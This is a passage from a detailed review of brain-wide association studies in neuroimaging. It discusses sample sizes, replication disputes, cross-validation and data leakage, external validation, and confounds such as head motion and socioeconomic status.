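Spisak and colleagues use the neurologic pain signature as an example of a small study of this kind producing a model that works. The signature is a weighted pattern of fMRI activity that tracks how much pain a person feels at a given moment. A team led by Tor Wager, one of Spisak's coauthors, developed it with a training sample of only 20 people. In tests on more than 600 people from 20 independent studies, the effect size was 2.3 standard deviations, nearly three times the conventional threshold for a large effect. Repeated measurements of the response also agreed well, with a reliability of 0.84.

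Spisak and colleagues say that a larger training sample would mainly improve estimates of how much each brain area contributes, rather than improve predictions. They note, however, that the signature predicts states within a person, not traits. It can indicate that someone is in more pain now than a few minutes ago, but that doesn't mean it can identify who is unusually sensitive to pain or who will develop chronic pain.

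A dependable effect, like the Stroop effect, may still be a poor measure of how people differ. De Haas gives an example from his own work on the Thatcher illusion, in which a face with upside-down eyes and mouth looks grotesque when upright but fairly normal when the whole face is inverted. All 36 observers showed the illusion in both halves of the trials, but its size in one half correlated at only 0.20 with its size in the other. For a different illusion, the correlation was 0.84. Testing people before scanning them lets researchers find such a problem while it is still cheap to fix.

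Momentary states are also harder to study across people than lasting traits. *On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models* used scans of the brain's white-matter pathways to predict 58 phenotypes. With up to 425 people in the first sample, predictions replicated for 16 of the 32 stable traits, compared with 5 of the 26 measures that vary from day to day. A single mood score depends partly on the day it was taken, so studying such a state probably requires measuring the same person on many days.

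### Six patients scanned for months

Lynch and colleagues (2024) used this approach, called dense sampling, to study depression. They scanned six patients up to 62 times over a year and a half, according to *A commentary on frontostriatal salience network expansion in individuals in depression* (Buehler, Zhang and Roiser, 2025). This gave them enough data to draw the boundaries of 20 brain networks for each person instead of relying on an average map. The salience network, which helps direct attention to important events, took up much more of the cortex in the patients than in 37 people without depression, a difference of 1.99 standard deviations.

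In three further groups of 42, 45 and 48 patients, the difference was between 0.77 and 0.84 standard deviations. That is still large, equivalent to a correlation of nearly 0.4 in groups of equal size, but it is less than half the original estimate. With six patients and 37 controls, a difference has to be at least about 0.89 standard deviations to be significant, so if the later values are correct, any significant result from the first comparison had to be inflated. Scanning each patient dozens of times can produce very accurate individual maps, but it doesn't make six patients more representative of everyone with depression.

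Dense sampling also seems less essential to this finding than it first appeared, because several replication groups had only about an hour of fMRI data per person. Buehler and colleagues add that the network's average size varied widely between groups of healthy people, from 3.17% of the cortex in the original controls to 1.27% in one of the larger datasets. No single cutoff could separate patients from healthy people across these groups.

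Lynch and colleagues also used the sizes of all 20 networks to distinguish 144 people with depression from 37 without it, and were right almost 80% of the time. Buehler and colleagues suspect that the unequal groups inflated this figure. Labeling everyone as depressed would have been right for about 80% of the sample, so the result is little evidence that network sizes can identify depression unless the accuracy calculation gave the two groups equal weight.

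In the ABCD Study, the network was already 36% larger on average in 57 children who later developed clinically significant symptoms of depression than in 57 who did not. This suggests that the expansion comes before the illness. But the team did not match the children on family circumstances or early stress, either of which might affect both the brain and the risk of depression.

The size of the network stayed much the same within each patient when symptoms changed, but connectivity varied with mood. Science News' *A brain network linked to attention is larger in people with depression* reports that in two patients scanned over many months, the connection between the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in seeking rewards, and the anterior cingulate cortex weakened when they felt less joy. Two people are too few to show how common this pattern is. However, a study that scanned each patient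 only once might have found the larger network but would have missed the link with mood.

### Better tasks for comparing people

Two groups responded to the 2022 findings by arguing that researchers don't always need thousands of scans. Gratton and colleagues, in *Brain-behavior correlations* (2022), say researchers can either detect small effects with very large samples or look for larger effects in focused studies. Rosenberg and Finn, in *How to establish robust brain–behavior relationships without thousands of individuals* (2022), accept that sample size matters but recommend also improving the scans, behavioral measures and prediction methods. They also want researchers to test models on new people, in other datasets and at later times.

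In The Transmitter's *To improve big data, we need small-scale human imaging studies*, Finn argues that large projects spend too much of their scanning time on rest, which is easy to standardize but often reveals little about how people differ. A task can bring out differences that are invisible at rest, as a stress test does for the heart. In some cases, she writes, models based on task scans explained up to five times as much of the variance in a phenotype as models based on resting scans of the same people. Scans taken during even a finger-tapping task predicted fluid intelligence better than resting scans did. Films and stories also look promising.

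Explaining five times the variance would raise a correlation from 0.06 to 0.134 and cut the number of people needed from 2,180 to about 430. But Finn's figure describes the best cases for models that combine many brain features, and single connections may gain much less. When Marek and colleagues added three tasks to the resting scans of the ABCD children, the strongest associations hardly changed. However, they used conventional tasks, and Finn argues that better ones may exist.

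The right task may depend on the trait. In *Personality traits vary in their association with brain activity across situations*, Hardikar, McKeown and colleagues (2024) compared the Big Five traits with brain activity in 13 task conditions from the Human Connectome Project. No trait had a significant association that held across all conditions, but three had associations that varied with the task. For example, people more open to experience showed relatively more activity in the default mode network while listening to a story, and relatively less while receiving rewards in a gambling game.

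In repeated samples, at least 95% of the estimates for these associations had the same sign once the samples reached 222 to 459 people. This doesn't establish that a few hundred people are enough, because the samples came from the same dataset in which the researchers had selected the associations, as in the memory study by Geissmann and colleagues.

Finn suggests that individual laboratories try out new tasks in small studies, so that large projects can adopt the tasks that work in several of these studies. If a laboratory tries ten tasks on 50 people each and none is related to the phenotype, the highest of the ten correlations will still average about 0.22 by chance. A task selected this way therefore has to work in new people before a large project uses scanning time on it.

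## Predicting a trait from the whole brain and testing the prediction on new people

Researchers can also get a stronger correlation by combining many brain features in one model. No single connection in the ABCD data correlated above 0.16 with a phenotype in new children, but many weakly informative connections can together predict a phenotype better than any one of them. But a model with many adjustable weights also learns chance patterns in its own sample, so its accuracy means little until researchers measure it on people the model has not learned from.

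### How a model learns from 77,421 connections

The data for such a model form a table with one row per child and one column per connection. In each half of the ABCD sample, the table has 1,964 rows and 77,421 columns. If every column could have its own weight, infinitely many sets of weights would reproduce every child's score perfectly, and most of them would be useless for predicting any other child's score.

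Marek and colleagues therefore shortened the table first. They used principal component analysis, which finds sets of connections that tend to be strong or weak together and replaces the thousands of columns with a much smaller number of component scores. They kept enough components to cover half of the variance in connectivity. Support vector regression, a kind of regression that ignores small errors and discourages large weights, then gave each component a weight:

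predicted score = b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + b_k c_k

Here c₁ to c_k are a child's component scores and b₀ to b_k are the weights the model learns. To test the model, the researchers kept the components and weights fixed, applied them to the children in the other half, and correlated the predicted scores with the real ones. Predictions in new children were worse when the model used the 5,000 to 15,000 connections most strongly related to the phenotype instead of components.

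They also used canonical correlation analysis, which handles several phenotypes at once. It weights the brain components and the subscales of a test so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. Because it fits weights on both sides, it can fit chance patterns in the data even more easily.

Even if none of the k components in an ordinary regression is related to the phenotype, the model will by chance account for an average of k/(n − 1) of the variance in the n people it was fitted to. With 25 components and 100 people, that is about a quarter of the variance, or a correlation of 0.5.

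Fitting noise also makes predictions worse for people outside the sample, because the weights partly reflect chance patterns that those people don't share. The table shows both effects for 100 components that would predict a phenotype with a correlation of 0.40 if researchers knew the ideal weights. The values are approximate and apply to ordinary regression with no penalty on large weights.

| People used to fit the model | Correlation in the same people | Correlation in new people |
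|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

Both columns approach 0.40 as the sample grows, one from above and one from below.

In the 2022 study, models fitted to nearly 2,000 children had an average correlation of 0.46 in those children and 0.17 in new children, a drop of 63%. The averages cover cognitive tests and symptoms, with both methods and both brain measures. The models appeared to explain 21% of the variance, but only about 3% in new children. The best result was for predicting crystallized intelligence from connectivity, with a correlation of 0.39 in new children.

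Multivariate models tended to predict a phenotype more accurately when it also had strong univariate associations. Across the 41 phenotypes, the accuracy of the multivariate predictions correlated at 0.79 with the strength of the best univariate associations. A phenotype with almost no univariate associations is therefore a poor candidate for a multivariate model too.

### Cross-validation and the case for smaller samples

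Spisak and colleagues objected that a careful study would not report the in-sample value of 0.46. Standard practice is cross-validation. With 500 people and ten folds, a researcher divides the sample into ten groups of 50, fits the model to 450 people and predicts the scores of the remaining 50. The researcher repeats this for each group, so that everyone has a prediction from a model fitted without their data, and then correlates the 500 predictions with the real scores.

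To show the difference, they took data from about 1,000 adults in the Human Connectome Project and shuffled the scores so there was nothing to predict. The correlation was still about 0.5 without cross-validation, but averaged zero at every sample size with it. On the real scores, cross-validated estimates matched the results in a separate replication sample, except that they were slightly too low in small samples.

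Single estimates still varied a lot in small samples, and cross-validation can't prevent that. With 100 people, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.1, so a model with no predictive power will sometimes show a correlation of 0.2 by chance. Selective publication can therefore inflate the published correlations even if every study uses cross-validation correctly.

Spisak and colleagues then asked how many people are needed for a replicable prediction. They drew pairs of equal-sized samples and looked for the size at which a prediction that was significant in the first sample had at least an 80% chance of being significant in the second. They tested six phenotypes: age, total cognitive ability, fluid intelligence, episodic memory, cognitive flexibility, and inhibition, measured with the flanker task, in which people have to ignore distracting symbols.

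With the 2022 study's own algorithm, three of the six (age, cognitive ability and fluid intelligence) reached 80% power and replicability with fewer than 500 people. The researchers then switched to ridge regression, which chooses weights that minimize

Σ (actual score − predicted score)² + λ Σ b²

The second term penalizes large weights, so the model relies less on chance patterns that would require them. They also replaced ordinary connectivity with partial correlations, which describe how two regions vary together after accounting for all the others. With these changes, 75 to 500 people were enough for five of the six phenotypes. Cognitive ability needed only 75 for replication and 100 for adequate power. The sixth phenotype, the flanker task, is known for low reliability. It replicated with 375 people but did not reach 80% power with 500.

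### The same code in a different dataset

Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues replied that the dispute was mostly about terminology. A cross-validated estimate is an out-of-sample estimate, so it should agree with another out-of-sample estimate from the same dataset. Models fitted with Spisak and colleagues' method overfit their training data as much as the original ones. They also pointed out that the 2022 study had always tested replication on children whose data were not used to fit the model, so inflated in-sample values could not have affected its replication rates.

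This is correct. Spisak and colleagues showed in their comment that researchers can avoid reporting an inflated value, but this does not change the value of 0.17 in new children.

In the more important part of their reply, a test, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues ran Spisak and colleagues' code, including the cross-validation, on data from the ABCD children. They predicted each of 32 phenotypes from connectivity and again from cortical thickness, for a total of 64 predictions.

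| People used to fit each model | Share of the 64 predictions that replicated |
|---|---|
| 75 | 0% |
| 500 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 31% |

A researcher who used 500 children instead of 1,000 would therefore miss more than half of the predictions that replicate with 1,000. Even total cognitive ability, the strongest case, needed 200 children to fit the model and another 200 to test it, and the prediction's accuracy was about 40% lower than in the Human Connectome Project. The newer method also lost its advantage in the ABCD data, where it predicted cognitive ability about as well as the 2022 method did.

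The choice of phenotypes explains some of the contrast. The six were age, which is not a behavior, and five cognitive measures that correlate with each other at 0.37 on average. None was a psychiatric symptom. If one of the cognitive measures can be predicted from the brain, the others probably can be too, so "five out of six" represents fewer separate successes than it seems to.

The datasets also differ in diversity and scan length. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues emphasize that the Human Connectome Project sample is more uniform, with 76% white participants compared with 56% in the ABCD Study. But its scans were also longer, and the attenuation formula suggests that the difference in reliability between the two projects would alone lower a correlation by about 22%. By this estimate, which is rough for a model that combines many connections, shorter scans could account for perhaps half of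 the lost accuracy. The comparison in the reply can't separate the effect of shorter scans from that of a more diverse sample.

The reply also argues that Spisak and colleagues' estimates are unbiased for the model that a given small sample produces, but that this model is worse than one from a large sample, as the last column of the table of 100 components shows. Averaging a thousand small univariate studies would give the right correlation if all of them were published, whereas averaging a thousand small multivariate studies would give the accuracy of a badly trained model.

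By the end of this exchange, both groups agree that researchers must test a model on data it was not fitted to, and that the size of the true effect determines how many people a study needs. Both also accept that some predictions replicate with a few hundred people, though Spisak and colleagues warn against generalizing from their six phenotypes. The groups still disagree about whether the predictions that replicate in small samples should guide planning. A few hundred people may well be enough to predict cognitive ability from hour-long scans. For a symptom score or an untested phenotype, the ABCD results are the safer guide, and they suggest that even 1,000 people will usually not be enough.

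*On the replicability of diffusion weighted MRI-based brain-behavior models*, a later paper from Spisak's own group, supports that caution. With up to 425 people to fit the model, each of five measures of white-matter connections replicably predicted only about 28% of 58 phenotypes. Predictions that accounted for more than about 5% of the variance typically needed fewer than 300 people. The researchers argue that if a phenotype needs more than 425 people, the effect will account for less than about 2% of the variance, which is too small to be useful.

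That last step is questionable, because the accuracy of a model depends on how many people it learned from. In the example with 100 components, a model fitted to 200 people accounts for about 2.5% of the variance in new people, while one fitted to 10,000 accounts for 15%. Poor accuracy at 425 people therefore doesn't show how accurate a model fitted to a much larger sample would be.

Few laboratories collect even that many. *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, a systematic review, found that three-quarters of newly collected samples had 141 people or fewer. It calculated that the resources for those 318 studies could have supported 63 studies with 343 people each, a sample large enough to detect a correlation of 0.15.

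### Training on thousands and testing on dozens

A small laboratory could avoid the problem by using a model whose weights another group has estimated from a large dataset. The laboratory then only has to check the model's predictions in its own participants. Geneticists already do this when they apply scores from genome-wide studies to small samples.

In *Leveraging the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study to improve behavioral prediction*, Makowski, Brown and colleagues estimated how large a sample is needed to test such predictions on new people. They repeatedly fitted models to 90% of the children in the ABCD study and predicted total cognitive ability in the other 10%, keeping siblings in the same group. Predictions from brain structure and from resting connectivity each had a correlation of about 0.28 with the children's actual scores. Predictions from brain activity during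 a working-memory task had a correlation of 0.425. In this task, children see a series of pictures and indicate whether each one matches the picture two steps earlier. The researchers compared brain activity during this task with activity during an easier version.

The content of the task made a large difference. When the researchers instead compared the same children's responses to faces and places, the correlation was only 0.126. The correlation for accuracy on the working-memory task itself was higher, at 0.503. Symptoms were harder to predict than cognition with every type of scan.

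From these correlations, Makowski and colleagues concluded that a replication sample of 41 people is enough to reproduce the association between task activity and cognitive ability, and that about 100 are enough for the associations with structure and resting connectivity. These numbers don't include the people used to train the models, which for the task activity result were about 5,000 children. The figure of 41 comes from the usual power formula with r = 0.425, and nobody tested the model in a separate study of 41 people. With a sample that size, the 95% interval around 0.425 would run from about 0.14 to 0.65, which is enough to show that the correlation is probably not zero but not to estimate it precisely.

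When the researchers fitted models to only about 100 children, the models still predicted cognitive ability with an average accuracy of 0.34, although results varied widely between samples. That is better than the resting-state results suggest and supports Finn's argument for using tasks. But cognitive ability is, again, easier to predict than most traits. *From maps to models* simulated small task-fMRI studies with data from the Human Connectome Project and found that power was mostly well below 80% with 100 people. The working-memory task was one of the best, but it reached 80% for only 5 of 24 behavioral measures.

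### How test data leak into the model

Cross-validation works only if no information about the test participants influences the model. Researchers call violations of this rule data leakage, and they can go unnoticed. *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 57 predictive imaging studies, ten of which may have had leakage because they simplified the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets.

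To measure how much such mistakes distort the results, they predicted age, reasoning ability and attention problems from resting connectivity in four datasets, first with a correct analysis and then with deliberate mistakes. The table gives the correlations for one dataset, a Human Connectome Project sample of several hundred children and young people.

| Procedure | Attention problems | Reasoning | Age |
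|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cross-validation | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Connections selected with the test participants included | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 20% of participants duplicated | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.84 |

The result in the second row comes from choosing the connections too early. The model used the 5% of connections most strongly related to the phenotype. If researchers choose these in the whole sample and only then divide it into folds, they pick connections that happen to correlate with the phenotype in the test participants as well. These chance correlations make the model's predictions look more accurate than they are. Vul and colleagues found the same error in small correlational studies, which used simpler analyses. Researchers can avoid it by repeating every step that uses the scores, including the selection of connections, inside each fold.

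Leakage inflated predictions most for traits that the brain predicts poorly. The result for age, which the brain predicts well, hardly changed. Attention problems couldn't be predicted without leakage, but with it the prediction looked better than the best leak-free prediction in the 2022 study. A respectable correlation therefore doesn't show that the analysis was sound.

Not all mistakes inflated the results. Putting members of the same family in both the training and test data made almost no difference in the full samples, and raised correlations by at most 0.04 in a sample made up only of twins. Removing the effects of covariates such as age from the whole sample at once made predictions worse. With only 100 people, the effect of a mistake was much less predictable than with 400.

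Rosenblatt and colleagues also report q², which compares the model with the simplest possible guess:

q² = 1 − (model's mean squared error / mean squared error of guessing the average)

For attention problems, q² was −0.13 with correct cross-validation, so guessing the average for everyone would have been more accurate than using the scan. A study is easier to judge if it reports q² as well as the correlation, because the correlation doesn't reflect whether predictions are too high, too low or too spread out.

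Some leakage comes from the inputs. According to *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, studies that try to identify autism from scans report accuracies of 95% to 100% when they add questionnaire data. Clinicians diagnose autism from behavior, so a questionnaire about that behavior may nearly give the model the diagnosis.

### Testing in an outside dataset

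Even without leakage, researchers can overfit by trying many models and keeping the one with the best cross-validated result. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues cite a biomarker competition in which cross-validated results improved the longer researchers worked with the data, but the models with the best cross-validated results did worse on data the organizers had held back. They also note that published multivariate correlations mostly run from 0.25 to 0.9 and get smaller as samples grow. That pattern resembles the 2022 in-sample results more than the out-of-sample ones, although cross-validation is supposed to be routine.

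An outside dataset protects against this because the researchers had no access to it while building the model. It also differs in scanner, procedures and participants, so a model that relied on quirks of one project will fail on it. The autism benchmark describes a blind competition in which the best entries reached an area under the curve of about 0.80 on the organizers' private data and 0.72 at a site added later. The area under the curve is the chance that a model scores a random person with autism higher than a random person without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

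Results for intelligence and symptoms are similar. *Choosing explanation over performance* fitted models of intelligence to 610 people from the Human Connectome Project and tested them on 196 others from the project. The same brain networks predicted well in the second group, but accuracy was substantially lower in a Dutch collection of scans that used different tasks and intelligence tests, so some of the loss may come from the measures. *Limited generalizability of multivariate brain-based dimensions of child psychiatric symptoms* applied a model of symptoms from the ABCD Study to Generation R, a study of children in Rotterdam, with limited success.

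That paper also distinguishes two tests that researchers often confuse. In one, they repeat the whole analysis in a new dataset and check whether the results are similar. In the other, they apply the original model, with its weights unchanged, to the new people, and only this test shows that the model could be used elsewhere.

Adkinson, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Brain-phenotype predictions can survive across diverse real-world data* that some predictions hold up in datasets that differ from the training data. In *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers*, models of executive function and language worked in all 12 combinations of training and outside datasets, though the correlations ranged from below 0.10 to above 0.25.

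In the same study, the researchers divided the connections into ten non-overlapping groups and fitted a separate model to each. In one outside test, a model built from the first group predicted executive function at 0.14 and a model from the ninth at 0.13. With 428 people, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference, but both groups of connections clearly carried some information. A researcher who had published only the first model might have presented its connections as the brain basis of executive function. Marek and colleagues likewise found that the weights of individual features still varied between samples of nearly 2,000 children, so a model can predict reliably even when researchers can't yet tell which parts of the brain matter.

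An external test also needs enough people. In *Power and reproducibility in the external validation of brain-phenotype predictions*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues ran more than 900 million simulations to study how the training and external sample sizes together affect power. Strong predictions needed a few hundred people in each sample, while weaker ones needed hundreds to thousands. In the 100-component example, a model fitted to 2,000 people has an accuracy of 0.35, and about 62 outside participants would give 80% power to confirm it. A model fitted to 200 people has an accuracy of only 0.16, so it would need about 305. Both participant counts assume that accuracy doesn't fall in the new dataset, but it usually does.

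The most convincing tests also fix the analysis in advance. *Pain-free resting-state functional brain connectivity predicts individual pain sensitivity* trained its model on data from only one study, then tested it under a preregistered plan at two other research centers with different equipment and staff. This model predicts differences between people, unlike the neurologic pain signature, so it is a useful example of how a smaller laboratory can validate a BWAS.

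### What the prediction is worth for one person

Suppose a model passes every test and its predictions correlate with people's actual scores at 0.39, the best result of 2022. It would account for 15% of the variance in scores, but its typical error would be only 8% smaller than that of a prediction made without a scan, because √(1 − 0.15) = 0.92.

On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a child with a predicted score of 106 would have a 95% chance of scoring between 79 and 133. The model would correctly identify the higher scorer of two random children about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If a school used the model to find the lowest-scoring tenth of children, only about 26% of those it picked would be in that group. These calculations assume that scores follow a bell curve.

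At the average out-of-sample correlation of 0.17, using the scan reduces the prediction error by only about 1.5%. A model would need a correlation of 0.87 to cut the error in half.

A vocabulary test measures crystallized intelligence directly and costs far less than a scan, so nobody needs the scan. Prediction is more valuable for outcomes that no test can measure yet, such as who will become depressed or which treatment will help. A modest correlation could be useful there if it added to what a doctor can learn by asking questions. A study with clinical aims should therefore compare its model with one that uses only age, history and symptoms.

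### Identifying depression from a scan

Psychiatric studies often sort people into groups instead of predicting a score, and they report the share sorted correctly, which can be very high. *Classification of Different Therapeutic Responses of Major Depressive Disorder* used structural scans of 52 people to separate patients who had responded to treatment from those who had not, with 82.9% accuracy, and patients from healthy people, with 82% to 91% accuracy. The review *Personalized Diagnosis and Treatment for Neuroimaging in Depressive Disorders* lists accuracies of 70% to 94% from structural scans.

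These percentages can be converted into correlations and compared with the small ones in the rest of this field. If a model's output follows a bell curve with the same spread in two groups of equal size, 83% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.69 between the output and the diagnosis, and 91% to 0.80. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of 0.17 gives 57% accuracy and 0.39 gives 66%. The published accuracies thus imply associations several times as strong as those that large studies find for symptoms.

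Some of the difference could be real. Comparing severely ill patients with healthy volunteers is like scanning only people at the extremes of a trait, which strengthens a correlation. But Stolicyn, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Automated classification of depression from structural brain measures*, note that most such studies used small samples of patients with current symptoms and did not try to replicate their results in larger ones. Chance alone can change results a lot in small samples. The comparison of the two patient groups included 35 people, so the 95% interval around 82.9% runs from about 67% to 92%, without accounting for selective publication.

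High accuracy in a study with equal numbers of people with and without a condition is also weak evidence that a scan would be useful in a clinic. Suppose a scan correctly identifies 80% of people with depression and 80% of people without it, and a doctor uses it to screen 1,000 people, of whom 50 are depressed. The scan will flag 40 of the 50 with depression and 190 of the 950 without it, so only about one in six of the people it flags will have depression.

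## Ruling out head motion, family income and other confounds

A brain measure can predict a trait in thousands of new people without being directly connected to it. This usually happens because of a confound, a third factor that affects both and makes them vary together. For example, restless children move more in the scanner, which distorts their measured connectivity, and their parents may also report more attention problems.

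If a confound is the only link between two measures, their correlation is the product of their correlations with the confound. Suppose head motion correlates at 0.3 with the measured strength of a brain connection and at 0.2 with attention problems. The measured connection strength and attention problems then correlate at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, even though head motion is the only link between them. That equals the cutoff for the strongest 1% of associations in the ABCD data.

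Adding participants doesn't solve this problem, because every estimate has three parts:

estimate = true association + bias + random error

Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but bias stays the same. With 100 people, a spurious correlation of 0.06 is smaller than its standard error of 0.10. With 10,000 people, it is six standard errors from zero and will almost certainly replicate in a second sample of 10,000. Replicating it in an outside dataset doesn't rule out bias either if restless people also moved more during those scans. Marek and colleagues designed the 2022 study to measure random variation between samples, so a study can be as large as they recommend and still be badly biased.

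### How head motion distorts connectivity

Even head movements of less than a millimeter alter the fMRI signal. They make connections between distant regions look weaker and connections between nearby regions look stronger, as Kay, Montez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations*. Some researchers concluded that autism weakens long-distance connections, but those connections looked weaker because the autistic participants had moved more.

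Standard cleaning software removes much of the distortion that head motion causes in fMRI data. Among 9,652 children in the ABCD study, head motion accounted for 73% of the differences between children in how much their fMRI signal varied before cleaning, and 23% after. But even in the cleaned data, motion was more strongly related to connectivity than any of the 45 traits that Kay and colleagues examined.

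Of these traits, 39 correlated significantly with head motion, but none above about 0.13, compared with 0.2 in the example. At 0.13, the same distortion would produce a correlation of about 0.04, which is still four times the median association in the ABCD data. The problem may be worse in clinical studies, because people with autism or attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) move more than others.

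### The motion impact score

Researchers often adjust for each person's average head movement, but this assumes that distortion increases linearly with movement. Kay and colleagues developed a more direct test, the motion impact score. It relies on the fact that a child's weight or reasoning ability stays the same during a 20-minute scan, while head movement changes from second to second.

For each child, researchers split the images into the half with the least movement and the half with the most, and calculate connectivity in each. After adjusting both halves for average movement, they subtract one from the other and check whether the difference varies with the trait. If it does, the association depends on movement. They repeat the calculation with random splits of the same scans to find out how large a difference chance would produce.

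In 7,270 children from the ABCD study, head motion significantly inflated associations for 19 of 45 traits and weakened them for 17. Some traits showed both effects, because motion can inflate associations in one brain network and hide them in another. All five physical traits (age, sex, height, weight and body mass index) had inflated associations. Motion only weakened associations for a test of reasoning with visual patterns, so ignoring motion can also make researchers miss real associations.

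A trait's correlation with motion did not predict whether motion inflated its associations, so a low correlation doesn't rule out inflation. The score also needs a large sample. With about 5,000 children, it detected that motion inflated associations with body mass index 88% of the time, but detected that motion weakened associations with reasoning only 55% of the time. A nonsignificant score in a study of 200 people is therefore weak evidence that motion had no effect. In a very large study, however, a significant score doesn't show that motion explains the whole association.

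### What strict motion limits cost

The most effective remedy is censoring, in which researchers discard images with too much head movement and exclude anyone with too little data left, as in the 2022 study. Discarding images with more than 0.3 mm of movement reduced the number of traits with inflated associations from 19 to 5 and excluded 5% of the children. A limit of 0.2 mm left only one such trait, height, and excluded 11%.

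A limit of 0.1 mm excluded 36% of participants and did not reduce inflation further. It did reduce the number of traits with weakened associations from 17 to 9, which the 0.2 mm limit had not done. But boys moved more than girls, so the sample went from 52.6% boys to 51.6% girls. The averages of 11 traits also shifted by more than 1%. The 2022 study used a stricter limit of 0.08 mm.

In a study of ADHD, strict censoring tends to remove the children with the most symptoms. The remaining children differ less in their symptoms, which weakens any real correlation. The result also may not apply to the patients the researchers wanted to understand. Kay and colleagues consider 0.2 mm a reasonable limit for most purposes. They also suggest recruiting more people from groups that move a lot and scanning them for longer.

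### Family income and neighborhood

Family circumstances affect children's sleep, stress and schooling, so they may affect both their brains and their test scores. In the 2022 study, adjusting for family background lowered the strongest 1% of correlations by an average of only 0.014. The adjustment included parents' income and marital status, race, ethnicity, gender, family and study site, but no direct measure of the child's neighborhood. The average also covered many phenotypes, some of which have little to do with income.

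Marek and several of the same colleagues returned to the question in *Patterns of brain-wide associations reflect socioeconomics* (2026), which related 649 variables to brain measures in 2,316 ABCD children and repeated the analysis in 2,263 others. The strongest correlation with any single connection was 0.24, for a rating of the social and economic opportunities in the child's neighborhood. For the total score on the NIH Toolbox, which the paper treats as IQ, the maximum was 0.16. Of the 40 variables most strongly linked to connectivity, 37 described socioeconomic circumstances, and the other three concerned sleep and screen time.

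The map of associations with IQ also looked much like the map for neighborhood opportunity, with a correlation of 0.72. The neighborhood associations were strongest in motor and sensory regions, where connectivity varies with tiredness and stress, rather than in the frontal and parietal regions that support reasoning. Nico Dosenbach, the senior author, told Scientific American that the brains of poorer children look more tired and stressed, not less intelligent.

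Models trained to predict IQ failed when they were trained only on children from better-off neighborhoods, where IQ and socioeconomic status did not correlate. The models that worked predicted socioeconomic status better than they predicted IQ, despite being trained on IQ scores. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning, because the model relies on something that merely accompanies the target. Selecting children by neighborhood can also narrow the range of their scores, which would weaken predictions even without shortcut learning.

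It is less clear how much of the link with IQ remains after adjustment. According to Mesa (2026), in *IQ’s link to brain structure, function in children may be a mirage*, Marek considers it eliminated, but the paper's abstract describes it only as weaker. The standard formula for adjusting a correlation gives a rough idea:

adjusted r = (r_bp − r_bc × r_pc) / √((1 − r_bc²)(1 − r_pc²))

Here b is the brain measure, p the phenotype and c the confound. IQ correlated at 0.31 with neighborhood opportunity. The maximum correlations for a single connection were 0.24 with opportunity and 0.16 with IQ. If one connection had both, adjusting for opportunity would reduce its correlation with IQ to about 0.09, which is still more than half the original. Adjusting for more of the family's circumstances might reduce it further. *From school climate to brain development* reviews other ABCD studies in which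 brain measures were still related to school performance after such adjustment.

These findings don't prove that poverty changes the brain. Russ Poldrack, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, pointed out to Mesa that socioeconomic status had a stronger link with connectivity than with cortical thickness, which changes more slowly. Part of the association may therefore reflect the child's state on the day of the scan. Scanning the same children after good and bad nights of sleep would help test this.

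### When adjustment removes too much

The correlation of 0.06 in the attention problems example has two possible explanations. Movement may distort the scan, which would make the correlation an artifact. Or an unusually strong connection between two brain regions may make a child restless, and the restlessness may lead to attention problems. The association would then be real, and restlessness would be a mediator, a step through which the brain connection affects attention.

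The three correlations can be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.06 in both cases, and adjusting for movement then gives zero in both. Zero is correct in the first case, but in the second the adjustment has removed the effect under study. Researchers cannot distinguish the cases with any statistical test on these three numbers, so they need other evidence, such as the comparison of still and restless parts of the same scan.

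Whether to adjust for income also depends on the question. If a study asks whether a brain connection contributes to test scores, income is a confound if it affects both the connection and the scores. *Associations among socioeconomic disadvantage, longitudinal changes in within-network connectivity, and academic outcomes* (Rakesh, Sadikova and McLaughlin, 2025) instead examines changes in connectivity as a possible mechanism linking disadvantage to school grades, so adjusting for disadvantage would remove the effects being studied. Adjusting for sleep would also hide part of the effect of poverty if poor children's brains differ partly because they sleep less.

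If parents' abilities influence both their earnings and, through genes, their child's abilities, adjusting for income removes some inherited differences that researchers want to keep, along with the effects of money. The unadjusted correlation may then be too high and the adjusted one too low.

Adjustment can also remove too little of a confound's effect, because researchers measure confounds imperfectly. If the measure of head motion in the example had a reliability of 0.7, adjusting for it would reduce the spurious correlation from 0.06 to about 0.02. Even a correlation that small would be statistically significant in a sample as large as UK Biobank's.

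### People who don't fit the model

A model that relies on social circumstances tends to be wrong about people whose scores aren't typical of those circumstances. *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes* (Greene, Shen and colleagues, 2022) used brain connectivity to classify people as high or low scorers on 16 cognitive measures. The models beat chance on 14 of them but consistently misclassified many of the same people, who often had little education but high scores, or a lot of education but low scores. Age, race and head motion showed similar patterns, and results were comparable in two other datasets.

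Reversing a model trained on correctly classified people made it work for misclassified people in another dataset. This is not very surprising, because choosing people whom a model gets wrong selects those with the opposite pattern. The relationship between errors and education is better evidence that the errors were systematic, since random errors would not depend on schooling. But the models had not learned only about background, because in most cases connectivity was still related to test scores after Greene and colleagues controlled for education and the other factors.

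*Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity* (Li, Bzdok and colleagues, 2022) compared prediction errors for Black and white Americans matched on test scores and on factors such as age and head motion. In the Human Connectome Project, errors were larger for Black participants on five of the six measures that the models could predict reasonably well. In the ABCD Study, errors were larger for Black participants on four of ten measures and larger for white participants on one.

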